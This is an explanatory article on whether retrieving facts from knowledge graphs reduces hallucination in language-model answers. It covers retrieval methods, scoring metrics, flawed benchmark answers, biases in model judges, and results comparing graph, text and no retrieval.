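# Does retrieving facts from a knowledge graph reduce hallucination in language model answers?

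## What graph retrieval is and how it could prevent hallucination

A language model's false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as its true ones. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt before the model answers. Most systems use text retrieval, which fetches passages of text, usually by their similarity to the question. Graph retrieval fetches facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as entities (people, places, organisations) joined by named relations.

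Language models usually make fewer factual errors when they are given relevant, correct facts from a knowledge graph than when they answer without retrieval. The advantage over text retrieval is smaller and depends on the question and the data.

*Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025) reviewed nine publications and concluded that graph facts can significantly improve benchmark scores. The results are more mixed when graph retrieval is compared with text retrieval. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the same questions with Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024. Text retrieval did better on questions that depend on a single detailed fact, while some graph systems did better on questions that require linking several facts. These findings are about whether answers were correct, which is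 only part of what "hallucination" covers.

### Two senses of hallucination

A language model's answer can be factually wrong, or it can lack support in the evidence the model received. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, classifies the first as a failure of factuality and the second as a failure of faithfulness. Many bad answers fail in both ways, but some fail in only one.

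*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark from Meta, includes such a case. A user gives the model a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. If it had answered Mars, it would have reported the document correctly, but the answer would have been false.

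Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or with the model's training data. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and after the Paris Games it still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. By their definition, it has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. They make this distinction because judging truth requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. But their definition is also hard to apply, because hardly anyone outside the developer can search a model's training data, and the benchmark has to assume that the data includes Wikipedia. Someone who relies on the answer is misinformed whatever the cause, and outdated knowledge is one of the problems retrieval ought to fix. It is more useful to count both factual errors and inconsistencies with the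 prompt or training data as hallucination, and to say each time which is meant.

Papers on hallucination often label it "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but they define "extrinsic" differently. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the source material. *Hallucination to Truth* calls a hallucination extrinsic if it adds information that no supplied evidence can verify, whereas Bang and colleagues use the label for content inconsistent with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definitions shifted as models moved from specific tasks to open-ended writing, and stresses that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

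### Triples, hops and the two sources of graphs

A triple is one fact in a knowledge graph, made up of an entity, a relation, and a second entity or a value such as a date. Wiki Education's *Presenting facts, not context*, a training page for editors of the public database Wikidata, turns the opening sentence of Marie Curie's Wikipedia biography into three triples: her occupation is physicist, her occupation is chemist, and her field of work is radioactivity. The sentence also describes her research as pioneering, but the triples leave this out.

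Lost context can matter for factual questions too. A graph might record that Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland. Both facts are true, but Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when she was born in 1867. Unless the graph attaches dates to its facts, a model can't tell from them that the city was under Russian rule at the time.

*Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a knowledge graph as a subset of $E \times R \times E$, where $E$ is a set of entities and $R$ is a set of relations. The order of the entities in a triple matters, because "Lippmann advises Curie" and "Curie advises Lippmann" are different claims. A hop is one step along a relation, so a two-hop question needs two linked facts. Several linked hops make a path. A subgraph is the connected part of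 the graph that a system retrieves for one question.

Knowledge graphs are either curated or extracted. A curated graph is a database that people maintain, such as Wikidata or the discontinued Freebase, which Zhou and colleagues put at 88 million entities and 126 million triples. An extracted graph is built by a language model or other software from a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's contracts. Curated graphs mostly hold public knowledge, and editors can correct them. An organisation with private documents usually has to extract its own graph, and any misreading during extraction is then stored as a fact.

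The approach grew out of knowledge-base question answering, older research on answering questions from databases of facts. *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes two traditions within it. Semantic parsing translates the question into a formal query and runs it on the database. Information retrieval methods, which the paper counts as a form of graph retrieval, collect facts related to the question and use them to produce an answer. According to Han and colleagues, early work mostly searched existing graphs; building graphs from ordinary text came later.

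### One question, step by step

The answer to the question "In which country was Marie Curie's doctoral adviser born?" is Luxembourg. Her adviser was the physicist Gabriel Lippmann, and a model that has learned only that he was a French physicist may well answer France. The mistake is natural because Lippmann's parents were French, the family moved to Paris when he was a small child, and he made his career there.

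Three triples lead to the right answer:

- Marie Curie, doctoral advisor, Gabriel Lippmann
- Gabriel Lippmann, place of birth, Bonnevoie
- Bonnevoie, country, Luxembourg

The American Institute of Physics lists Lippmann as Curie's adviser at the University of Paris. EntityFacts' *Gabriel Lippmann*, a copy of his Wikidata record, gives his birthplace as Bonnevoie, now part of Luxembourg City. The Nobel Prize's page, *Gabriel Lippmann*, gives it as Hollerich, Luxembourg, the locality that then included Bonnevoie, so both sources place his birth in the same country. Answering the question takes three hops, one more than it seems to need, because the record names a district rather than a country.

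Surveys divide the work of a graph retrieval system differently. Peng and colleagues split it into indexing, retrieval and generation stages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025) lists a query processor, a retriever, an organizer and a generator, all working from a data source. The Curie question is easiest to follow in five steps.

Someone first has to choose or build a graph, and the system can only find facts that are in it. Wikidata has a relation for doctoral advisers, but the undated blog post *Academic ancestor graphs from Wikidata* describes its coverage as "a bit spotty", so the link might be missing for a less famous scientist. A graph extracted from text can also record the wrong relation. For example, biographies of Curie mention that she began work in Lippmann's laboratory in 1893. A model could turn such a sentence into a triple that records Lippmann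 as her employer, and a search for her adviser would then find nothing.

Next, software matches the names in the question to entities in the graph, which gives the search its starting point. This step is called entity linking. If the question said only "Curie", the software might pick Marie's daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie, whose doctoral adviser was Marie Curie. The search would then end in Warsaw, and the system would wrongly answer Poland. If the software picked Marie's husband Pierre, the answer would still be right, because AIP lists Lippmann as his adviser too. A score for the final answer alone would not reveal that mistake.

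From the starting entity the system retrieves triples, paths or a subgraph. This step brings together the separate facts that the answer depends on. A simple method collects everything within a set number of hops. Zhou and colleagues tested three more elaborate ones:

- RoG has a language model propose sequences of relations that might lead to the answer, then looks up the paths that fit.
- ToG has the model explore the graph one step at a time and keep the most promising branches.
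- G-Retriever cuts out a compact subgraph around the entities and relations that look relevant.

Some systems use the graph mainly to locate relevant text. HippoRAG2, one of the systems in Han and colleagues' comparison, finds relevant entities and returns the passages connected to them.

Retrieval can stop too early. A search that stops two hops from Curie reaches Bonnevoie, which is not a country. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem with the question "which country was Justin Bieber born in?" from WebQSP, a widely used set of questions to be answered from Freebase. They deleted the triple that gave Bieber's nationality as Canadian, but the graph still contained a path from his birthplace, London in Ontario, to Canada. RoG answered with the city and G-Retriever with the province.

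Retrieval can also follow the wrong relation, which is easy to miss when the answer is still correct. The benchmark's path to the answer for the Bieber question used his nationality, which happens to match his country of birth. Lippmann's Wikidata record lists two nationalities, France and Luxembourg, so the same shortcut would put a true fact in the prompt that points to the wrong answer.

The system must then convert the retrieved facts into text that a language model can read. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) call this linearization in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. Their prompts listed up to 20 triples above each question, in lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". In this format, the first link of the example would read "Marie Curie doctoral_advisor Gabriel Lippmann", and only the word order shows who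 advised whom. A model that reverses the order takes Curie for the adviser and may answer with her country of birth.

Last, the model combines the triples into an answer, though it can also disregard them. Li and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, with prompts that always contained the triples leading to the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The model still hallucinated on some questions. They attribute this to bare triples lacking the context and repetition of ordinary prose, which makes the model fall back on what it learned in training. In the Lippmann example, the model could then answer "France".

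Both senses of hallucination apply to this last step. If the prompt contains the three correct triples and the model answers France, the answer is false and the evidence contradicts it. If the graph wrongly gave Paris as Lippmann's birthplace, that answer would still be false, but the evidence would support it. A model that ignored the faulty triple and answered Luxembourg from memory would be correct but unfaithful to the evidence.

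Peng and colleagues write the process as a probability. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer, $\mathcal{G}$ the whole graph and $G^*$ the best subgraph for the question. Then

$$p(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) \approx p_\phi(a \mid q, G^*)\; p_\theta(G^* \mid q, \mathcal{G})$$

The right-hand factor is the probability that the retriever selects $G^*$, and the left-hand factor is the probability that the language model gives answer $a$ after reading it. An exact calculation would add up this product over every possible subgraph, but the number of subgraphs can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so the approximation keeps only $G^*$. Because the factors multiply, losses at the two steps compound. If a retriever finds the right subgraph for 80 questions in 100 and the model reads the right answer from it 90% of the time, that yields 72 correct answers, and any other correct answers come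 from the model's memory or luck. Neither factor measures whether the facts in $\mathcal{G}$ are true, so a system could score perfectly on both and still repeat every error in its graph.

### Why a graph might help, and what it cannot guarantee

The clearest advantage of a graph is that it records relations such as place of birth and nationality separately. A language model given a passage that introduces "the French physicist Gabriel Lippmann" may guess that he was born in France. A system that follows the place-of-birth relation in a graph is less likely to guess.

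Graphs also suit questions whose facts lie in different documents. A text retriever looks for passages that resemble the question, so it will find pages about Marie Curie and her studies. But a page that records Lippmann's birth in Bonnevoie may not mention Curie, so it may rank too low to be included in the prompt. A graph search can find his birthplace by following the adviser relation from Curie to Lippmann, regardless of how the documents are worded. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that similarity of meaning alone does not capture how items relate. A text system can also connect these facts by searching again once it has found Lippmann's name. Han and colleagues found that repeated searching of this kind generally improved both text and graph systems.

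Peng and colleagues consider the compactness of triples a benefit, because long retrieved passages fill the prompt and models tend to miss material in the middle. Li and colleagues consider it a weakness, because isolated facts give the model little context. Both views can be true. A system that returns triples together with the sentences they came from loses some brevity but recovers some context.

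Graph retrieval can also make errors easier to trace. When a system logs the triples it retrieved, a person can check each one and find the step that failed, which is much harder when the answer comes from the model's memory. In the Curie example, a reviewer would need to verify three short statements.

A graph cannot guarantee a true answer, though. If it lacks Lippmann's birthplace, the system should abstain (say that it does not know), but retrieval does not stop the model from answering "France" instead. If the stored birthplace is wrong, the user gets the wrong answer with a source attached, which may make it more convincing. The log records what was in the prompt, but the model may not have based its answer on that. It could produce "Luxembourg" from memory even with all three triples in the prompt, and the log would be the same.

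## How to measure whether hallucination has fallen

Most tests of graph retrieval ask a system questions with known answers, called gold answers, and count how many it gets right. Hallucination may not have fallen when the share of right answers rises, though papers often treat the rise as evidence that it has. A system that declines to answer less often can give more right answers and also more wrong ones.

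### Scores for short answers

Exact match gives credit only if the output is identical to the gold answer. Hits@1 gives credit if the first answer that the system lists is among the gold answers, and plain "Hit" accepts a gold answer anywhere in the list. Answer-set F1 compares everything the system listed with everything on the gold list. It combines precision $P$, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of gold answers that the system found:

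$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 suits questions with several answers, which *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) describes as common in question answering over graphs. Many papers also report an "accuracy" that counts an output as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in it.

Suppose the question is "In which fields did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes?" and the gold answers are physics and chemistry. The table shows scores for five possible outputs. For "accuracy", an output gets credit if it names either field.

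| Output | Exact match | Hits@1 | F1 | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, chemistry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Physics, chemistry, peace | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Physics | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Literature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second output includes an invented Peace Prize but gets full marks on Hits@1 and accuracy. Its F1 is higher than that of "physics", which is true but incomplete. The answer "literature", which is false, gets the same result as "I don't know" on all four scores.

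The accuracy check is weaker still when the output is a full sentence. If the gold answer is Luxembourg, "Lippmann was born in Luxembourg and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" passes, although his prize was for physics. So does "He was born in France, not Luxembourg". *KG-RAG* (2024) uses an even looser check that accepts any answer sharing a word with the gold answer, so "University of Warsaw" would match "University of Paris". Its separate hallucination score treats phrases such as "I don't know" as a sign of hallucination, though the researchers reviewed the flagged answers by hand.

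Exact match, by contrast, rejects true answers. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about what the Australian dollar is called, where the gold answer is "AUD" and "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. On a new set of questions, they had GPT-4o-mini recheck every answer that failed exact match. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.2% for GPT-4o without retrieval, and from 50.7% to 60.2% for PoG, a graph retrieval system that uses GPT-4o. Changing the scoring rule raised each result by about nine points, while adding the graph raised it by five or six. Comparing scores from papers that match answers differently is therefore of little use.

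A language model used to score other models' answers is called a model judge. Using a judge doesn't always change the score much: on its version of WebQSP, BYOKG-RAG scored 86.6% on Hits@1 and 86.8% with a judge. A judge can also apply stricter rules than string matching. *Text-Graph Synergy* (2026) instructs its judge to reject any answer that contains incorrect facts or states uncertainty. The first rule would catch the invented Peace Prize, but the second means that wrong answers and abstentions are still counted together.

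### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

An invented example shows why the two need separate counts. Two systems answer the same 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 50% |
| Errors among answered questions | 35 ÷ 95 = 36.8% | 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7% |
| Right minus wrong | 25 | 40 |

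System A is more accurate, but system B gives far fewer false answers. If a paper reported only accuracy, a reader who wanted less hallucination would wrongly choose A.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does $c$ times as much harm, system A scores $60 - 35c$ and system B scores $50 - 10c$, so A is better only when $c$ is below 0.4. That might be the case in a trivia game, but $c$ would be much higher in a hospital.

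The error rate among answered questions can also mislead. A system that answers one question correctly and abstains on the other 99 has an error rate of zero but is of little use. Given the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can calculate a score that reflects how they weigh wrong answers against abstentions.

The same scoring problem appears in tests of real systems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five training methods, rather than retrieval, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, using 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Before the extra training, the model gave 34 right answers and 154 wrong ones and abstained 812 times, based on counts calculated from the paper's percentages. After training with one method, FactGRPO, it gave 52 right answers and 534 wrong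 ones. Accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but the number of false answers more than tripled. Another method, FLAME, raised accuracy among attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the model gave two fewer right answers than before and abstained more often.

*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems, scores a wrong answer lower than a missing one. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and contains no hallucinated content, 0.5 if it is useful but has minor errors, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong. Without the half marks, the average score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, all divided by the number of questions. *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) reports a similar penalty score for graph retrieval alongside Hits and F1.

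### Scores for longer answers

An answer of several sentences can be partly true, so a single verdict on it loses information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences they examined from ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their method scores an answer in three steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
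2. Check each claim against a reference source, usually Wikipedia.
3. Report the share of claims that the source supports.

If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is the reference source, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. For example, "Gabriel Lippmann was a physicist, born in France, who won a Nobel Prize" splits into three claims. Wikipedia supports two of them, so the sentence scores 67%. A model's FActScore is the average of such scores over the prompts it answered.

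In 2023, human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3% and those from PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, 71.5%. Min and colleagues then used language models to automate the steps, and the automated scores were within two percentage points of the human ones.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, turning "he won a Nobel Prize" into "Gabriel Lippmann won a Nobel Prize". It then drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs several searches, five by default, and decides whether the results support the claim.

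Web search finds support that a single Wikipedia page lacks. A biography of Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. That is true, but it isn't on Flaherty's own page, so FActScore marks the claim unsupported. Zhao and colleagues had people check 786 claims with the whole internet available. FActScore agreed with these checkers on 70% of claims, and SAFE, which uses web search, agreed on 84%. SAFE cost 49 cents and took 28 minutes per answer, compared with about 2 cents and 40 seconds for FActScore.

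Both scores measure precision and ignore omissions, so a biography consisting only of "Lippmann was a physicist" scores 100%. Shorter answers also tend to score better. When Zhao and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at around 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. A graph system that gives terse answers could therefore outscore a text system that gives long ones, even if the two would score the same at equal length.

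Detecting omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. *WildGraphBench* (2026), a benchmark for graph systems, has such a list for its summary questions. It reports both precision and recall, where recall is the share of expected statements that appear in the summary. A true statement missing from the list lowers precision, so a low precision score doesn't necessarily mean that the summary contains false statements.

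Padding, the opposite of omission, raises an answer's score by adding true claims. If the sentence about Lippmann gained seven more true claims, its score would rise from 67% to 90%, even though it would still give the false birthplace. Researchers disagree about how common irrelevant padding is. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements and dropped SAFE's relevance check. For most of the models they trained, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers. When they used an automatic filter to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points on VeriScore, a successor to FActScore and SAFE. However, when two of the researchers checked a sample, the filter had been right about only 55% of the claims it removed. Padding probably does raise scores, but by less than those drops suggest, and the effect may vary between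 models.

The reference source can be wrong or incomplete. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article saying that the film *Kick* brought its director several debut awards, when a table in Wikipedia listed one. A model that repeated the error had copied its source faithfully. More often the source lacks the fact, and a true claim without support gets the same score as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, and the methods' ranking changed. They also checked claims by hand and found that VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many "unsupported" claims were true.

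The curated graph DBpedia comes largely from Wikipedia, so a system that retrieves from it can repeat a Wikipedia error that FActScore then counts as supported. Checking a sample against an independent source would reveal such errors.

Splitting an answer into claims also introduces errors. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that FActScore handles sentences one at a time and fails to identify what pronouns refer to, while SAFE sometimes changes the meaning of a claim when rewriting it. The claims can also change between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, fewer than half of the answers produced the same list of claims both times.

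FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong birth year. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, suggest that a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer may suit critical uses such as medical diagnosis. An answer with 19 true claims and one dangerous error would then fail instead of scoring 95%.

All these scores measure hallucination as factual error. To measure whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, the checker has to compare the answer with the retrieved facts. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) does this with GPT-4o-mini as judge and reports the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. A system can do well on this measure by repeating errors in the graph, so a full evaluation needs both checks.

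### Errors in the gold answers

Scores for short answers are only as reliable as the gold answers they are checked against, and many gold answers are bad. Zhang and colleagues audited 16 widely used sets of knowledge-graph questions. They sampled over 1,000 questions in total, including 100 from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of most of the other sets. Two people experienced in the field reviewed each question and settled disagreements by discussion.

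On average they judged 57% of the question-answer pairs to be factually correct. The rate was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, the two datasets most graph retrieval papers use. At these sample sizes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for WebQSP and six for CWQ, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the error rates are clearly high.

Some gold answers were wrong from the start. In WebQSP, the answer to when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA is 1984, the year of his debut, instead of 1995. Other answers are outdated. WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Others are incomplete. The GraphQuestions answer for the heraldic supporters on the British coat of arms includes the lion but not the unicorn.

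The outdated answers favour graph retrieval. WebQSP and CWQ draw their answers from Freebase, which has not been updated since 2016. A system that searches Freebase can find Humala and match the gold answer. A model trained on more recent data, or a text system that retrieves current news, may name a later president and be marked wrong. The graph would appear to improve accuracy, even though a user would consider the Humala answer an error. Comparing two systems that both search Freebase removes much of this advantage, but a system can still score higher by reproducing Freebase's mistakes more reliably.

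High scores on these sets may therefore include matches with faulty gold answers. BYOKG-RAG's 86.6% is well above the share of WebQSP answers that the audit judged correct, so if its version of WebQSP has similar flaws, many of its matches are with such answers. Some of those matches may still be true statements, since "lion" is true but incomplete. But a gain of two or three points on WebQSP could come from matching the answer key's errors more often.

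A benchmark can have correct gold answers and still be a poor test of retrieval. FreebaseQA did best in the audit, with 98.7% correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without any retrieval, which leaves little room for a graph to help.

Another weakness in published comparisons is that different systems use different language models and prompts (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025, *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*). In the results from Zhang and colleagues, RoG running on Llama 2 got 27.3% with the more lenient scoring, and PoG running on GPT-4o got 60.2%. But with no graph, Llama 2 scored 12.3% and GPT-4o scored 54.2%, so most of the 33-point difference between the systems came from the model rather than PoG's retrieval method.

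Newer question sets fix some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k from Wikidata and found 96.3% of a sample of 300 correct. But Cattaneo and colleagues found that 9.4% of its test questions contain the answer. Their own set, GTSQA, excludes such questions and includes the triples needed for each answer, so researchers can score retrieval separately from the final answer. They checked it against Wikidata as of July 2025. Its answers will also go out of date, but anyone can rerun the database query included with each question on a newer copy of Wikidata.

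### Bias in model judges

Some graph systems answer broad questions about a whole collection of documents. These questions have no single gold answer, so papers usually have a model judge pick the better of two systems' answers. A system's win rate is the share of questions for which the judge picks its answer.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this procedure by running LightRAG, a popular graph system, twice on the same questions and comparing the two sets of answers, which should have tied. GPT-4o-mini preferred one set by 90% to 10%, and four other judge models made the same mistake. The winning answers were longer and came first in the prompt.

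Swapping the order of two answers could shift the win rates by more than 30 points. With order controlled, an extra 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers averaging about 200 tokens produced a gap of over 50 points between the win rates. Results also varied by chance across five repeats of a comparison between plain text retrieval and FastGraphRAG, another graph system. Each won twice and one repeat was a tie, so a paper that ran the comparison once could have reported a win for either system or a tie.

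The questions in earlier evaluations were also poor. A language model wrote them from the beginnings and ends of documents. For the first Harry Potter novel, this produced a question about how to predict box office success, which the book can't answer. About half of the questions focused on minor characters from the opening, such as Mr Dursley. Zeng and colleagues instead sampled entities, relations and subgraphs from a graph of the documents and had a model write questions from these and the matching text. Forty readers rated the questions on whether the text could answer them, giving the new ones 4.40 out of 5 and the old kind 2.92.

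To correct the judging, they had the system with the shorter answer write a new one about as long as the other, and discarded pairs that still differed in length. The judge scored each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. They repeated the comparison 25 times and reported the spread of the results.

The gains shrank, and LightRAG's disappeared. The LightRAG paper reported a win rate of 66.7% against plain text retrieval on a collection of agriculture textbooks. The corrected rate was 39.1%, and text retrieval won more often. Part of the drop came from now letting the judge declare a tie, which it did in over 20% of cases in most comparisons, but ties alone can't explain why the order reversed. FastGraphRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG beat text retrieval across the three collections, but by less than 8 percentage points, measured as wins minus losses.

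The corrected comparison also has limits. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. The questions came from a graph, which may favor graph-based systems. Lengthening the shorter answer could also add errors, given what Zhao and colleagues found about length.

The larger problem for measuring hallucination is that the judge was not asked whether the answers were true. Its criteria were comprehensiveness, relevance, directness and "empowerment", which is roughly how well an answer helps the reader understand the topic. A fluent, thorough answer with three invented facts could win on all four, so win rates of this kind, corrected or not, are poor evidence about hallucination.

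### A protocol for comparing systems

A fair test of whether a graph reduces hallucination should:

1. Use the same language model and the same instructions in every system, including one with no retrieval and one with text retrieval.
2. Give the graph and text systems the same source material. If software extracts the graph from a set of documents, the text system should search those documents.
3. Allow each system the same number of tokens for retrieved material. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, Microsoft's GraphRAG used about 326,000 tokens per question and plain text retrieval about 4,200.
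4. Ask every system the same questions, and check a sample of the gold answers by hand first.
5. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Decide in advance how to count a right answer that comes with a false addition.
6. Include questions that the source material can't answer.

Asking each system the same questions lets researchers compare them question by question, which is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose system A gets 60 of 100 right and system B gets 50. If A alone is right on 15 questions and B alone on 5, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time between equally good systems. If A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20, the totals are the same, but the probability is about 20%. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Amatya and colleagues used for their short questions. It works equally well for comparing wrong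 answers, which is the most important comparison here.

It is also useful to record whether the retrieved material contained the gold answer, because this helps separate failures of retrieval from failures to use what was retrieved. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports abstentions and hallucinations separately for questions where the answer was retrieved and questions where it wasn't.

Unanswerable questions test whether a system abstains when it should. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, generated business documents from an invented database, then asked about people who didn't exist and details missing from particular documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, overall accuracy was 88.6% for Qwen3-Next-80B and 86.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. But Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to 40.9% of the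 unanswerable questions, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

With about 128,000 tokens of documents, the order reversed. Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated 9.6% of the time and Qwen3-Coder-480B 15.8%. The shorter test had only about eleven unanswerable questions, each asked eight times, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result. A reliable estimate needs many more unanswerable questions.

The simplest way to make a question unanswerable from a knowledge graph is to delete the triple that answers it. The evaluator then has to check that the graph has no other path to the answer, like the one in the Justin Bieber example.

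## Graph facts compared with no retrieval

The most basic test of graph retrieval gives a model the same questions with and without facts from a graph. Many such tests report only accuracy on short answers, but Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, asked for paragraph-long answers and checked the individual claims. Adding graph facts to GPT-4o's prompt reduced the share of claims that Wikipedia didn't support by almost half.

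### Open-ended questions over DBpedia

The OKGQA benchmark uses the curated graph DBpedia. It started with 850 questions, and an extended version has 2,050. A language model wrote the questions from templates. Some ask for a description, such as one of Albert Einstein's contributions to physics. Others ask why Nixon resigned in 1974, how the leadership styles of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates compare, or which fields Tesla might innovate in.

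For each question, the researchers collected every triple within two hops of the entities it mentions. This produced an average of 7,171 entities and almost 350,000 tokens per question, more than GPT-4o can take in one prompt. They cut it down with personalised PageRank, which simulates a random walk through the graph. The walk starts at the question's entities, follows links at random and sometimes jumps back to the start. Entities that it reaches often get high scores:

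$$\mathbf{p} = \alpha A^{\top}\mathbf{p} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ lists the entities' scores, $A$ holds the probabilities of moving between entities, $\mathbf{s}$ marks the entities in the question, and $\alpha$ is the probability of following another link instead of jumping back to them. Removing entities that scored below 0.00001 left an average of 48 entities, 152 links and about 2,450 tokens.

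### How the system picks triples, paths and subgraphs

PageRank uses only the entities in the question, not what the question asks about them, so the system also ranks every remaining entity and link by how similar its meaning is to the question. The top $k$ entities receive prizes from $k$ down to 1, as do the top $k$ links, and everything else receives 0. Each link also carries a penalty, which keeps the retrieved material small.

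Sui and colleagues tried three ways of using the prizes:

- Triple retrieval takes a fixed number of triples with the highest total prizes, whether or not they connect.
- Path retrieval starts from several high-prize entities and extends each path one link at a time, favouring links that add the most after their cost. It returns the best-scoring paths.
- Subgraph retrieval looks for the single connected piece of the graph with the best score, and this piece can branch.

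Paths and subgraphs have the same scoring formula, in which $p_v$ is the prize of an entity, $p_e$ the prize of a link and $c_e$ its cost:

$$S = \sum_{v} p_v + \sum_{e} p_e - \sum_{e} c_e$$

The question of where Marie Curie's doctoral adviser was born shows why connection can matter. Suppose $k$ is 5, each link costs 1, and the entity prizes are 5 for Marie Curie, 4 for Pierre Curie, 2 for Lippmann, and 0 for Bonnevoie and Luxembourg. The link prizes are 5 for Marie Curie's doctoral adviser, 4 for Lippmann's place of birth, and 3 for Bonnevoie's country.

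The triple "Bonnevoie, country, Luxembourg" then totals only 3. "Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie" totals 9 even if the spouse link has no prize, so triple retrieval could include the marriage and leave out the country. Path retrieval would keep the country, because the last link adds 3 to the path's score and subtracts 1. The whole path from Curie to Luxembourg scores 16, which is 7 for its entities plus 12 for its links, minus 3 for including those links.

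### Results for GPT-4o and a small open model

The researchers tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini did all the scoring. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE checks them against Google results. The table gives the percentage of claims that each method counted as supported. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o, FActScore | GPT-4o, SAFE | Llama-3.1-8B, FActScore | Llama-3.1-8B, SAFE |
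|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.3 | 82.5 | 45.1 | 79.3 |
| Question and four worked examples | 57.5 | 83.4 | 47.2 | 80.3 |
| Question, with step-by-step reasoning | 54.3 | 80.1 | – | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5 | 87.4 | – | – |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 | 62.4 | 85.4 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 86.3 |
| Subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 | 65.4 | 86.1 |

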